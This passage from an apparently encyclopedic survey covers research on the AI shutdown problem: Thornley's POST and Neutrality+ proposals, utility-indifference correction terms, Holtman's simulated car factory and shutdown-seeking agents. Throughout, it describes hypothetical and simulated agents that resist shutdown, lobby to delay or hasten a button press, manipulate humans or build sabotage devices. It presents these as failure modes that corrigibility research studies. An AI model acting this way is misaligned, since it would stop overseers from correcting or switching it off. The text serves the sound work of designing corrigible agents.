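People can also make resistance less attractive to agents. Thornley suggests pledging to work against the interests of agents that resist, for example by refusing to trade with them. A threat of earlier shutdown won't work on a neutral agent, so the threat has to involve something the agent values within a life of a given length. In Evidence of Power, the penalties would have to reduce the sum for Resist by more than 6. Most of the agent's gain comes in the long life, where it has just resisted successfully, and an agent that takes that success as evidence of its power may also doubt that people can punish it.

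Training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown is more promising. Thornley points out that even a weak and patchy aversion, which would not reliably restrain an ordinary agent, helps with a neutral one because it puts resisting at some disadvantage. If the agent would otherwise lose nothing by resisting, any aversion breaks the tie in favour of Allow. In Evidence of Power, an aversion that applied equally at both lengths would have to be worth more than 3 paperclips at each for the sum to favour Allow, and at least 7 for Neutrality to require it. A weak aversion isn't enough there, and a patchy one doesn't discourage every way of resisting.

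### How far the result extends

Thornley judges that ReSIC is true in almost all situations, but which situations it covers may matter more than how many. Thorstad limits his version of the shutdown problem to situations where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. An agent in those situations may well be unsure of its own power and able to deceive people, both features of the cases where ReSIC fails.

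The proof also assumes that the agent is neutral, and commenters on Thornley's posts questioned whether training would make it so. One pointed out that an agent's choices can depend on what it expects in extremely unlikely cases that it will never meet in training, such as people leaving it running after it has done something terrible. The commenter argued that if training could generalize that far, engineers could use it to make agents honest instead. Thornley answered that POST is simpler than honesty and easier to reward accurately.

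Another commenter objected to his proposed training method, which gives an agent less reward for repeating the same trajectory length across attempts. The agent might learn to pick a length at random at the start and plan everything around it. It would then have a reason to get rid of a bystander who might press the button at random and spoil the plan. A neutral agent would give up nothing to protect its chosen length, so this agent would not be neutral, but it could still pass a test for random choice between lengths.

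## Which other axioms the design gives up

Neutrality+ settles choices that Neutrality leaves open, such as whether to make a long-term investment, but an agent that follows it must violate the independence axiom as well as completeness.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants more money in its user's bank account. The agent can choose *Exploit*, which adds $1 at timestep 1 and nothing afterwards, or *Invest*, which adds nothing at timestep 1 and $3 at timestep 2. With either action, the agent's life lasts one timestep with probability 0.01 and two timesteps with probability 0.99.

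| Action | Dollars at length 1 | Dollars at length 2 | Sum | Expected dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 |

Exploit is better at length 1 and Invest is better at length 2, so Neutrality doesn't rank them. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares their sums, 2 for Exploit and 3 for Invest, and invests.

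To state the rule in general, let Xᵢ be what lottery X gives if the trajectory has length i, and let uᵢ be the agent's utility function for that length. If X and Y make the same finite set of lengths possible, a neutral+ agent chooses X over Y when

Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ).

An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses X over Y when

Σᵢ Pr(i | X) uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ Pr(i | Y) uᵢ(Yᵢ).

The second rule multiplies each utility by the probability of that length, so the agent can gain by changing the probabilities. The first rule leaves the probabilities out.

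### How Neutrality+ is built

Thornley assumes that, among lotteries of any single length, the agent satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. *Continuity* says that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Because the axioms apply to one length at a time, they don't conflict with POST. Together they give the agent a utility function for each length.

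The axioms don't fix the zero or the unit of each utility function. The choice of zero doesn't matter, since adding 10 to every utility at length 2 adds 10 to both sums. But the choice of unit does matter. If a dollar at length 2 were worth a tenth as much as a dollar at length 1, Exploit would score 1.1 and Invest 0.3.

The *Ramsey Yardstick*, inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, fixes the units. For any two lengths l and m, it says that

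uₗ(Xₗ) − uₗ(Yₗ) = uₘ(Xₘ) − uₘ(Yₘ)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between ½Xₗ + ½Yₘ and ½Yₗ + ½Xₘ. If X is the better result at both lengths, the first mixture contains the improvement at length l and the second contains the improvement at length m. Indifference means that the two improvements are worth the same.

Engineers can set the units by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. Suppose they want a dollar to count equally at lengths 1 and 2. *Early* gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ with equal probability, and *Late* gives ⟨0, shutdown⟩ or ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩ with equal probability. They train the agent to choose at random between the two. Random choice could also come from a preference gap, so they also train the agent to reliably choose whichever lottery they improve, for instance by raising the $1 in Early to $2.

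Thornley also uses transitivity and a weak form of independence. The independence condition says that if lotteries X and Y give each length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is indifferent between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z, for any lottery Z and probability p. He calls this Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, a name he also uses for a different condition in the First Theorem. Given this condition and transitivity, he proves that the choice of which pair of lotteries to set the units with does not affect the result.

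His proof of Neutrality+ builds a chain of lotteries between the two options. For Exploit and Invest, the chain could be:

1. Let A give each length probability ½, with $0 at length 1 and $2.50 at length 2. Invest is as good as A at length 1 and better at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to A.
2. Let B also give each length probability ½, with $1.25 at both lengths. Compared with A, B adds $1.25 at one length and takes away $1.25 at the other, so by the Ramsey Yardstick the agent is indifferent between A and B.
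3. B is better than Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers B to Exploit.

By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit. If there are more than two possible lengths, the weak form of independence lets us rebalance two of them without changing the others.

### Fixed weights

With equal units, a neutral+ agent acts as if every length were equally likely and its actions couldn't change that. Engineers can choose other units. Thornley says they can make the agent act as if one length were half as likely as another by making an extra dollar at the first length worth as much as an extra 50 cents at the second.

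This affects how readily the agent invests. With equal weights, the agent chooses Invest over Exploit only if Invest returns more than $2. If the weights are 0.01 for length 1 and 0.99 for length 2, a return of about $1.02 is enough, which is reasonable if those weights match the true probabilities.

However, the weights stay the same when the probabilities change. Suppose the agent learns that it has a 90% chance of early shutdown whatever it does, and Invest returns $1.05. Investing then adds only about 10 cents to the user's expected balance, while Exploit adds $1. The agent still invests, because 0.99 × 1.05 is more than 1. A neutral+ agent with these weights therefore makes long-term investments even when it is very likely to be shut down first, which is a behavior Thornley criticizes in some utility-indifference designs.

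Neutrality+ as stated also covers only finitely many lengths. But Thornley's argument that a competent agent never rules out a length seems to apply to every length, and a sum over infinitely many lengths may not have a finite value. He says a careful choice of units can deal with this. For example, if utilities are bounded, the sum stays finite when the weights shrink quickly enough as the lengths grow.

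### Complete preferences in deployment

For any two same-length lotteries, either one sum is higher or the sums are equal. If the sums are equal, the agent has no preference, but improving either lottery at any length makes the agent prefer it, so the agent is indifferent between the original two. Its preferences over same-length lotteries are therefore complete. Thornley argues that a deployed agent will face only same-length lotteries, so it will never have a preference gap between its options, even though the design began by rejecting completeness.

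Thornley accepts this consequence. Engineers create the gaps in training by giving the agent choices between lotteries of different lengths. The gaps then indirectly affect its behavior in deployment, where the agent ignores how likely each length is.

The deployed agent violates at least one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in its preferences over lotteries that make lengths 1 and 2 possible. If those preferences satisfied all four, a single utility function would assign a number to every trajectory of either length, including ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩. Unless those two numbers happened to be equal, the agent would give something up to make the higher-valued trajectory more likely, and the difficulty that Soares and colleagues found with two utility functions would return.

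The neutral+ agent avoids this even though its preferences over these lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, so it must violate independence. In deployment, this violation keeps it from resisting shutdown.

### How independence fails

Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate it with these lotteries:

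- X gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
- Y gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.
- Z gives ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

Choosing Y resembles resisting shutdown, because the agent gives up a dollar in the long life and makes the long life more likely. The table shows the expected dollars for each length of life.

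| Lottery | Length 1 | Length 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| ½X + ½Z | 1 | (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ½Y + ½Z | 1 | (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 ≈ 2.78 | 3.78 |

The agent prefers X to Y, but it prefers ½Y + ½Z to ½X + ½Z. Neutrality alone produces this reversal, since the lotteries in each pair are equally good at length 1.

The reversal happens because Z always leads to a long life with only $1. X seldom leads to a long life, so when we mix it with Z, five in six of the long lives come from Z and lower the average payoff. When we mix Y with Z, only five in nine come from Z. The agent ignores how likely a long life is but cares how good a long life is on average, and mixing changes that average.

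A neutral+ agent can also violate Better Chances, the First Theorem's condition that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X. In an invented example, lottery V has a 0.9 chance of length 1 and a 0.1 chance of length 2, and pays $1 only at length 1. Lottery W reverses the two lengths. Each lottery's expected payoffs at the two lengths sum to $1, so the agent prefers neither. If a fair coin decides between them, the expected payoff is 90 cents at each length, and the sum is $1.80. The agent would therefore give up almost 40 cents at each length to have the coin decide, although the user can expect 90 cents from V, W or the coin toss.

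If V paid $1.10, the agent would prefer V to W, but it would also prefer a 50% chance of V to a 90% chance, with W otherwise in both cases (the sums are about 1.89 and 1.59). Neutrality+ is therefore incompatible with Better Chances, which Thornley considers indispensable, although POST and Neutrality are compatible with it.

### Lederman's theorem

Giving up independence is less strange for an agent with incomplete preferences than for one with complete preferences. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance if the set of outcomes is rich enough. Thornley uses Negative Dominance to extend POST from trajectories to lotteries.

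Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer has no preference between (4, −2) and keeping what they have, (0, 0), and likewise none between (−2, 4) and (0, 0). Suppose they are also risk-neutral about gambles that involve only one fruit. With these numbers, the proof goes as follows:

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, an equal mixture of all four outcomes is also as good as (0, 0).
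2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the new mixture is better than (0, 0).
3. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), and an even chance of (4, −4) or (4, 0) is as good as (4, −2). By independence, an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is therefore better than (0, 0).

The consumer now prefers a lottery to (0, 0) without preferring either of its outcomes to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict remains if the consumer is risk-averse, or if a large enough gain in one fruit can make up for a loss of the other. Many economists and philosophers represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, which keeps independence but violates Negative Dominance under Lederman's assumptions. He develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance instead, and proves that the theory is consistent.

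Neutral+ agents also satisfy Negative Dominance and violate independence. They satisfy Negative Dominance because one lottery can have a higher sum than another only if it is better at some length. It must then contain a trajectory that the agent prefers to one in the other lottery.

Lederman's theorem doesn't force this choice on every POST-agent. His proof requires that more of either fruit is always an improvement, and for a POST-agent a longer life is not an improvement. The earlier agent that compares two lotteries only if each length has the same probability in both is a counterexample, because although it is useless, it satisfies POST, Negative Dominance and independence.

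A POST-agent can satisfy independence, but a neutral agent can't. The design loses independence at the step from POSL to Neutrality, where Thornley uses ILPACS, the condition against costly shifts of probability. He expects training for competence to make agents satisfy ILPACS. If he is right, that training will also make them violate independence.

### Can someone exploit the agent?

An agent that violates independence may change its mind in predictable ways. Suppose a coin toss that takes no time gives the agent Z on heads and a choice between X and Y on tails. Before the toss, the agent would rather get Y than X on tails, because 3.78 is more than 2.83, but once the coin lands tails, it prefers X.

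If the agent foresees this, it will pay to bind itself to Y in advance. Paying 40 cents at each length reduces the sum for the plan with Y to 2.98, which is still more than 2.83. The agent has then paid for an outcome it could have had for free by choosing Y after the toss. Philosophers call a set-up that exploits preferences this way a *money pump*.

Thornley's worry is that the threat of money pumps might lead an agent to change its preferences. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would resist shutdown whenever resisting led to Y and allowing shutdown led to X. He replies that

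- changing its own preferences would probably be difficult and costly for the agent, and people can make it more so
- a neutral agent would do it in the cheapest way, which would probably be easy for people to notice, and they could then shut the agent down
- the agent could hardly do better than to make itself shut down immediately after all but the very best news, which is fairly benign.

The first reply is reasonable, but weaker for an agent that can edit its own code or help train its successors. The second assumes that secrecy has no benefit at any given length, but the earlier example of a secretly built successor shows that it can. The third describes an agent that is fairly safe but not very useful. A solution to the shutdown problem must also keep the agent from deliberately causing its own shutdown.

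The agent could also avoid this money pump without paying anything, by making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley recommends that approach against the money pumps that target incomplete preferences. But here, sticking to the plan means choosing Y after tails, and Y is the lottery that resembles resisting shutdown. Engineers would therefore have to train an agent that sticks to its plans when doing so protects its preference gaps, but abandons them when they involve resisting shutdown.

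### Giving up continuity instead

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a design that gives up continuity. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human wants from her choices. The human, rather than the robot, has incomplete preferences, and they are unrelated to how long the robot runs. She may judge options by several standards and be unable to compare some of them. If the training process makes her pick one anyway, she may pick differently each time. This looks like irrationality to the robot and gives it a reason not to defer to her. The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the options.

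In the paper's shutdown game, the human prefers that the robot shut down if she has told it to, and that it stay on if she has told it not to. The robot therefore goes against her preferences if it blocks a shutdown she has asked for or causes one she has forbidden.

The paper also gives the instruction *lexical priority* over the task, so the robot compares options by the task only if they satisfy the instruction equally well. The utilities are "non-Archimedean" because no finite gain on the task can make up for a loss on the instruction.

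By giving up continuity, the design with lexical priorities prevents shutdown resistance in some cases where ReSIC fails. For example, a neutral+ agent resists shutdown in Thornley's Evidence of Power case, but a robot with lexical priorities that people have told to shut down won't evade the instruction for any number of paperclips. The robot can also satisfy independence by comparing expected values at the higher level first and using the lower level only to break ties. The table compares the two designs on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

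| Axiom | Neutral+ agent, all lotteries | Neutral+ agent, same-length lotteries | Lexical priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Fails | Holds | Holds if the task preferences are complete |
| Transitivity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Independence | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Continuity | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Lexical priority for obeying an instruction doesn't by itself stop the robot from influencing which instruction it gets. If the robot talks the human out of asking for a shutdown, it still obeys whatever she says. Manipulating her and leaving her alone therefore tie on obedience, and the robot chooses whichever is better for its task. To prevent this, the human's objections to manipulation would also need priority, and engineers would again face the problem of specifying what counts as manipulation.

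Strict lexical priority also causes a problem under uncertainty. Suppose one way of doing a task has a one-in-a-billion higher chance than another of making the robot miss a shutdown instruction. The robot always chooses the other way, however much worse the work is. Almost every action changes this chance a little, so the quality of its work would hardly ever affect its choices. To be useful, the robot would have to treat very small differences in probability as zero. Thornley's design can't do this, because a neutral agent reliably allows shutdown only if it takes into account even a one-in-a-billion chance of each trajectory length.

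## Utility indifference and its correction term

An agent with complete preferences has an incentive to influence its shutdown button unless it values shutting down exactly as much as staying on. Utility indifference keeps the two values equal by recalculating the value of shutdown whenever the agent's prospects change.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, or of the person, and then defect. But if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would not bother to do this, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

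To create this indifference, Armstrong links the explosives to a chance event such as a quantum measurement. The result is either 0 or 1, and 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives. He groups together all possible worlds that have the same history up to the measurement. In each group, let U₀ be the AI's average utility in worlds where the result is 0, and U₁ its average where the result is 1. He leaves the utility *u* of every world with result 0 as it is, and changes the utility of every world with result 1 to

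*u* − U₁ + U₀.

The two results now have the same average utility in every group. Armstrong proves that the AI therefore makes the same decisions before the measurement however likely an explosion is. Engineers can do this without understanding the AI's goals, but they need to be able to read and edit its utility function. Armstrong doubts that people could sort possible worlds into the right groups, and thinks it risky to leave the sorting to the AI.

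*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses an indifferent agent to address a related problem, in which an agent that learns its values from people manipulates what they teach it.

### The formula

Soares and colleagues replaced the measurement with a shutdown button that people control. In their two-utility model, let *a* be the agent's action before it observes the button, U_N its utility function for ordinary work and U_S its utility function for shutting down. The agent's overall utility is

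U_N if nobody presses the button

U_S + f(*a*) if someone does,

with the correction term

f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*].

The first expectation in the correction term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from continuing its work, which removes its reason to prevent a button press. Subtracting the second expectation cancels the utility it expects from shutdown itself, which removes its reason to cause a press. The correction depends only on the first action, so it doesn't affect which final action is best after a press, and the agent still shuts down.

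In the earlier invented example, staying on was worth 10 and shutdown was worth 4. The probability of a press was 0.1 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 0.9 for Cause. The correction adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the value of shutdown, so a press is also worth 10 and all three actions score 10. The table shows what happens when the agent's prospects improve.

| Staying on | Shutdown | Correction | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
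| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 996 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 (not updated) | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 |

In the last row, the correction is out of date and the agent prefers Prevent again. When the correction is up to date, the agent gains nothing by manipulating the button, so it won't give up even 0.01 units of ordinary work to do it. If manipulating the button didn't require giving up any work, the three actions would tie, as they do for a neutral agent.

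### What the design denies

A utility-indifference agent can compare all three actions because each has a single score. The agent is indifferent to whether someone presses the button, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. By the Second Theorem, improving either outcome would normally end this indifference, but the correction term changes the value of shutdown to match.

Suppose trajectory T ends in a press and has a shutdown payoff of 4. The correction term makes T worth whatever the agent expected from staying on. An unpressed trajectory worth 10.5 is therefore better than T if the agent expected 10 and worse if it expected 11, although neither trajectory has changed. T's value also falls if the agent loses the best action it could have taken after no press. The value the agent assigns to a trajectory thus depends on its beliefs and options, which is why Thornley classes the design as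 a violation of Option Set Independence.

We can also describe the same agent as ranking lotteries by how much ordinary utility they offer if nobody presses the button, which brings it closer to Thornley's design. This ranking doesn't depend on the other options, but it violates independence. Suppose lottery X leads to a press with probability 0.9 and is otherwise worth 10, while lottery Y leads to a press with probability 0.1 and is otherwise worth 9. The agent prefers X. If we mix each of them equally with a lottery that never leads to a press and is worth 0, the scores become about 0.9 for X and 4.3 for Y, so the preference reverses. Neutral agents violate independence in the same way.

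The ranking also excludes any lottery that is certain to lead to a press, because such a lottery has no unpressed case to average over. So the agent's preferences are complete only among lotteries that leave some chance of no press, much as a neutral+ agent's preferences are complete only among same-length lotteries.

### Acting as if nobody will press the button

The expected utility of action *a* is

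Pr(press; *a*) × (E[U_S | press; *a*] + f(*a*)) + Pr(no press; *a*) × E[U_N | no press; *a*].

By the definition of f(*a*), the bracket equals E[U_N | no press; *a*]. Both terms now multiply the same quantity, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so the whole expression reduces to

E[U_N | no press; *a*].

The probability of a press has dropped out. Soares and colleagues conclude that, until the agent observes the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it. It therefore works competently and won't sacrifice anything to influence the button. But it also won't sacrifice anything to prepare for a press, for example by keeping the shutdown mechanism working.

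The agent need not have any false beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two agents betting on a coin. One is certain of tails and will bet on tails at any odds. The other knows that heads is possible but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has bet, so it will also bet on tails at any odds. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two agents behave alike for any event they cannot influence. But an agent can usually influence whether a shutdown button is pressed, and a fixed reward would then give it a reason to cause or prevent the press. The shutdown problem therefore needs a correction term that varies.

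Engineers could try to give the agent the false belief directly. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, includes an argument against this. A very capable AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and since it would still prefer one outcome to the other, it might restore its original beliefs.

### An investment before an almost certain shutdown

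Neutral+ agents also ignore how their actions change the chance of shutdown, but they don't act as if that chance were zero. Thornley compares them to a person who is certain they can't affect their probability of dying at each moment, but who still plans for the possibility of an early death.

An example from Thornley shows the difference. The agent chooses between Exploit, which adds $1 to the user's account at timestep 1, and Invest, which adds money only at timestep 2. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, there is a 99% chance that someone presses its button before timestep 2. The table gives the return above which each agent chooses Invest. These figures are not in Thornley's paper.

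| Agent | Return needed |
| --- | --- |
| Maximizes the user's expected balance | $100 |
| Neutral+, equal weights for short and long lives | $2 |
| Neutral+, weight 0.01 for short lives and 0.99 for long lives | about $1.01 |
| Utility indifference | $1 |

If Invest returns $1.50, it adds an average of 1.5 cents to the account. The utility-indifference agent still chooses it over a certain dollar, while a neutral+ agent with equal weights takes the dollar. But that neutral+ agent would invest if the return were $2.01, which is also a poor choice for the user. The less weight engineers give to short lives, the more closely a neutral+ agent resembles a utility-indifference agent in this example.

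The two designs differ more when shutdown would cause a loss. Suppose the agent can take $50 out of the account at timestep 1 and put $53 back at timestep 2. The user loses $50 if someone presses the button in between, so the plan loses $49.47 on average. The utility-indifference agent compares the $3 it would gain if no one presses the button with a gain of $1 from the alternative, so it takes the money. Even if its shutdown utility counts the lost $50, the correction term cancels that loss. A neutral+ agent that weights short and long lives equally compares −50 + 3 = −47 with 1 + 1 = 2 and leaves the money alone. It would do the same with any weight above about 4% on short lives. This is an advantage of Neutrality+, though it depends on engineers choosing sensible weights.

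### Evidential and counterfactual corrections

In Soares and colleagues' formula, the agent's compensation is the utility it expects *given that* nobody presses the button. This condition matters because people are more likely to press the button when things are going badly, so if nobody presses it, that is evidence that things are going well.

In an invented example, a risky project is equally likely to go well and be worth 10, or go badly and be worth 2. People press the button with probability 0.1 if the project is going well and 0.9 if it is going badly. When nobody presses it, the project is going well nine times in ten, so the agent values the project at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The agent therefore prefers it to a safe project worth 8, although the risky project would be worth only 6 on average if the button didn't exist.

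Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges actions by what they are evidence for, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. A counterfactual correction gives the agent the utility it would have received in its actual situation if nobody had pressed the button. That is 2 when the project is going badly and 10 when it is going well, so the agent values the risky project at 6 and chooses the safe one. It acts as if someone had disconnected the button, whereas the agent with the evidential correction acts as if it had learned that nobody will press it. Only the evidential correction gives the agent a reason to arrange for presses to follow bad news. The two corrections do not differ in Armstrong's original proposal, because a quantum measurement is not evidence about how well things were going beforehand.

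It also matters when engineers set the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version that gives the agent whatever value it expects once it has reached a state where people can press the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid that state. The suggested alternative is to give the agent the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate other variants with a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 if a human check shows that it assigned a wristband wrongly. Since people check only 1% of attendees, the robot gives wristbands to everyone, including teenagers. They describe three ways to change its rewards so that it gains nothing from this:

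- With a *policy counterfactual*, its reward for a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The actual wristband no longer matters. Applied to shutdown, this would make the agent respond to what people would have done under some default policy, so Armstrong and O'Rourke don't recommend it where people need actual control.
- With a *causal counterfactual*, its reward for a drink depends on events that it can't influence. Here, these are whether the customer is old enough and is among the 1% whom people check. The robot doesn't know in advance whom they will check, so it treats every customer as if the check will happen.
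- With a *seamless transition*, the robot switches from a reward for wristbands to a reward for drinks. At the switch, it receives what it would have gone on to earn under the old reward, minus what it expects under the new one. The subtraction cancels the profit from extra wristbands.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman built a counterfactual correction and tested it in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six timesteps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can give up one car per timestep to lobby for an earlier or later press.

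In Holtman's simulations, the agent without a correction lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any lobbying power. At one level of lobbying power, raising the post-press reward for an electric car to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still delayed the press, and at 2.5 it made the press happen sooner.

Holtman's correction term is a one-time reward that the agent receives when someone presses the button that changes its reward function. It equals the reward the agent would receive from that moment on under the old function, minus what it would receive under the new one. With this correction, the agent made petrol cars until someone pressed the button and electric cars afterwards, and it did not lobby people about pressing it.

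The formula from Soares and colleagues did worse in the same factory. The simulated agent can predict the press with certainty, so the condition "nobody presses the button" has probability zero and the expectation is undefined. Armstrong had warned of a similar division by zero in 2010. When Holtman set the undefined values to zero, the agent lobbied again. He also tried removing the conditions and starting the calculation one timestep before the press, but the nine petrol cars from that timestep then counted as +18 under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones. The agent therefore got a bonus of 36 at the press, and at high lobbying power it lobbied to get the bonus sooner.

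Holtman's corrected agent also makes pointless investments. In one simulation, it knew exactly when the button would be pressed, yet it stopped production just before then to double the factory's capacity for petrol cars, and never used the added capacity. Holtman cautions that it is not fully accurate to say the agent acts "as if nobody will press the button", because its predictions of the press affect its choices in some unusual cases.

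The correction still leaves the agent some reasons to interfere with the button. If pressing or disabling it would increase car production, the agent will do so, much as a neutral agent may build its factory on top of the button. Holtman proposes making interference use up resources. For example, the agent could keep its old rewards only while an operations centre regularly sends it a cryptographically signed permission, which would be hard to forge.

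Subtracting the value of shutdown also lets the agent gain by making that value look low. In another simulation, the agent built a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected an agent with only the new reward function. No such agent existed, but the correction subtracted an estimate of the reward one would get. The device lowered that estimate, which raised the correction, and the agent lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier so that it would receive the correction sooner. Holtman fixed this by changing the calculation so that the imagined agent looks the same as the real one. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong page with the same title as Armstrong's paper, calls a similar correction flawed, citing an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. It treats a minus sign in front of a utility function as a warning sign in itself.

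### Training a learned agent

Armstrong, Soares and colleagues, and Armstrong and O'Rourke define utility or reward functions and prove how an agent that maximizes them would behave, but they don't train one. Holtman's simulated agent doesn't learn either, since it knows from the start how its world works and searches through every possible future. He argues that his correction would also make a learning agent safer if its model of the world met certain conditions, and he cites work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on indifference techniques that address one way learning can go wrong. These papers describe a target for engineers, but not a tested way to instil the corrected utility function in a large trained model.

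One difficulty is that the correction must match the agent's own expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world, and note that if it doesn't, the calculation must use the agent's model instead. Engineers would therefore need to know what a trained agent expects from staying on and from shutting down, and update that knowledge as the agent's expectations change. If they overestimated the correction by 0.1 in the example with Prevent, Leave and Cause, Cause would beat Leave by 0.04, and the agent would accept any loss smaller than that to get its button pressed.

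Training for POST doesn't require engineers to match two values in this way, because they can observe the trajectory lengths that the reward depends on. Thornley reports that this training worked well when he and his co-authors tried it on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

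## Shutdown-seeking goals and what they do to the button

Designers who use utility indifference or POST try to remove an agent's reasons for influencing its shutdown button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose giving the agent a reason to get the button pressed. The agent's only final goal is to shut down, and it does useful work because people control access to shutdown and grant it in return.

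They call the barriers between the agent and shutdown an *unfriendly environment*, and suggest barriers that only a dangerous capability can overcome. For example, engineers who worry about hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it once the agent has finished its tasks. An agent that can't hack does the tasks, but if it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down before its new skill harms anyone. Engineers who worry about internet access can put the shutdown instructions on a website.

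### When a reward maximizer prefers to stop

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed earlier that an idealized agent can prefer its own termination. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward and can learn any computable environment, but that no real computer could run. In the paper's model, a dead agent receives no more observations or rewards, and the agent values death the same as a reward of 0 forever.

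The analysis begins with a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive expected total reward, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. In an invented example, the agent can work for three timesteps, idle for three timesteps or die immediately.

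| Option | Total with rewards from 0 to 1 | Total after subtracting 1 from each reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 |
| Idle | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 3 × (−0.7) = −2.1 |
| Die immediately | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 3 from both working and idling leaves working better than idling. Shutdown loses nothing, so it moves from last place to first. In Thornley's terms, the subtraction affects only preferences between trajectories of different lengths, and a POST-agent has no such preferences.

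Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could make an agent destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They also warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents (2024)* calls this kind of agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut itself down instead of working. The unfriendly environment is meant to make such an agent useful.

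### Accepting the theorems' conclusion

A shutdown-seeking agent can satisfy every condition of the First Theorem and also have complete preferences. Its designers accept the theorem's conclusion that an agent that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it.

The Second Theorem doesn't create a dilemma for this agent either. In Thornley's example of 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, the agent prefers the short one every time. If it has a secondary goal, it can still prefer finding more facts to finding fewer among trajectories of the same length. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this version, with an agent whose primary goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal, if it can't, is to help people.

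Shutdown-seeking designs still fail to solve the shutdown problem as Thornley defines it, because the agent tries to get its shutdown button pressed. The argument for them is that this kind of manipulation is less harmful than resisting shutdown. People can give a shutdown-seeking agent everything it wants by switching it off, whereas an agent that wants to make paperclips may always want more.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three further advantages:

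- *The goal is easy to specify.* Engineers could define shutdown as the agent's computing power falling below a threshold, and train the agent by rewarding it for pressing a button. The same goal would do for an agent that writes code and one that runs a business. They think this would be much easier than training an agent to have the exact balance that utility indifference requires.
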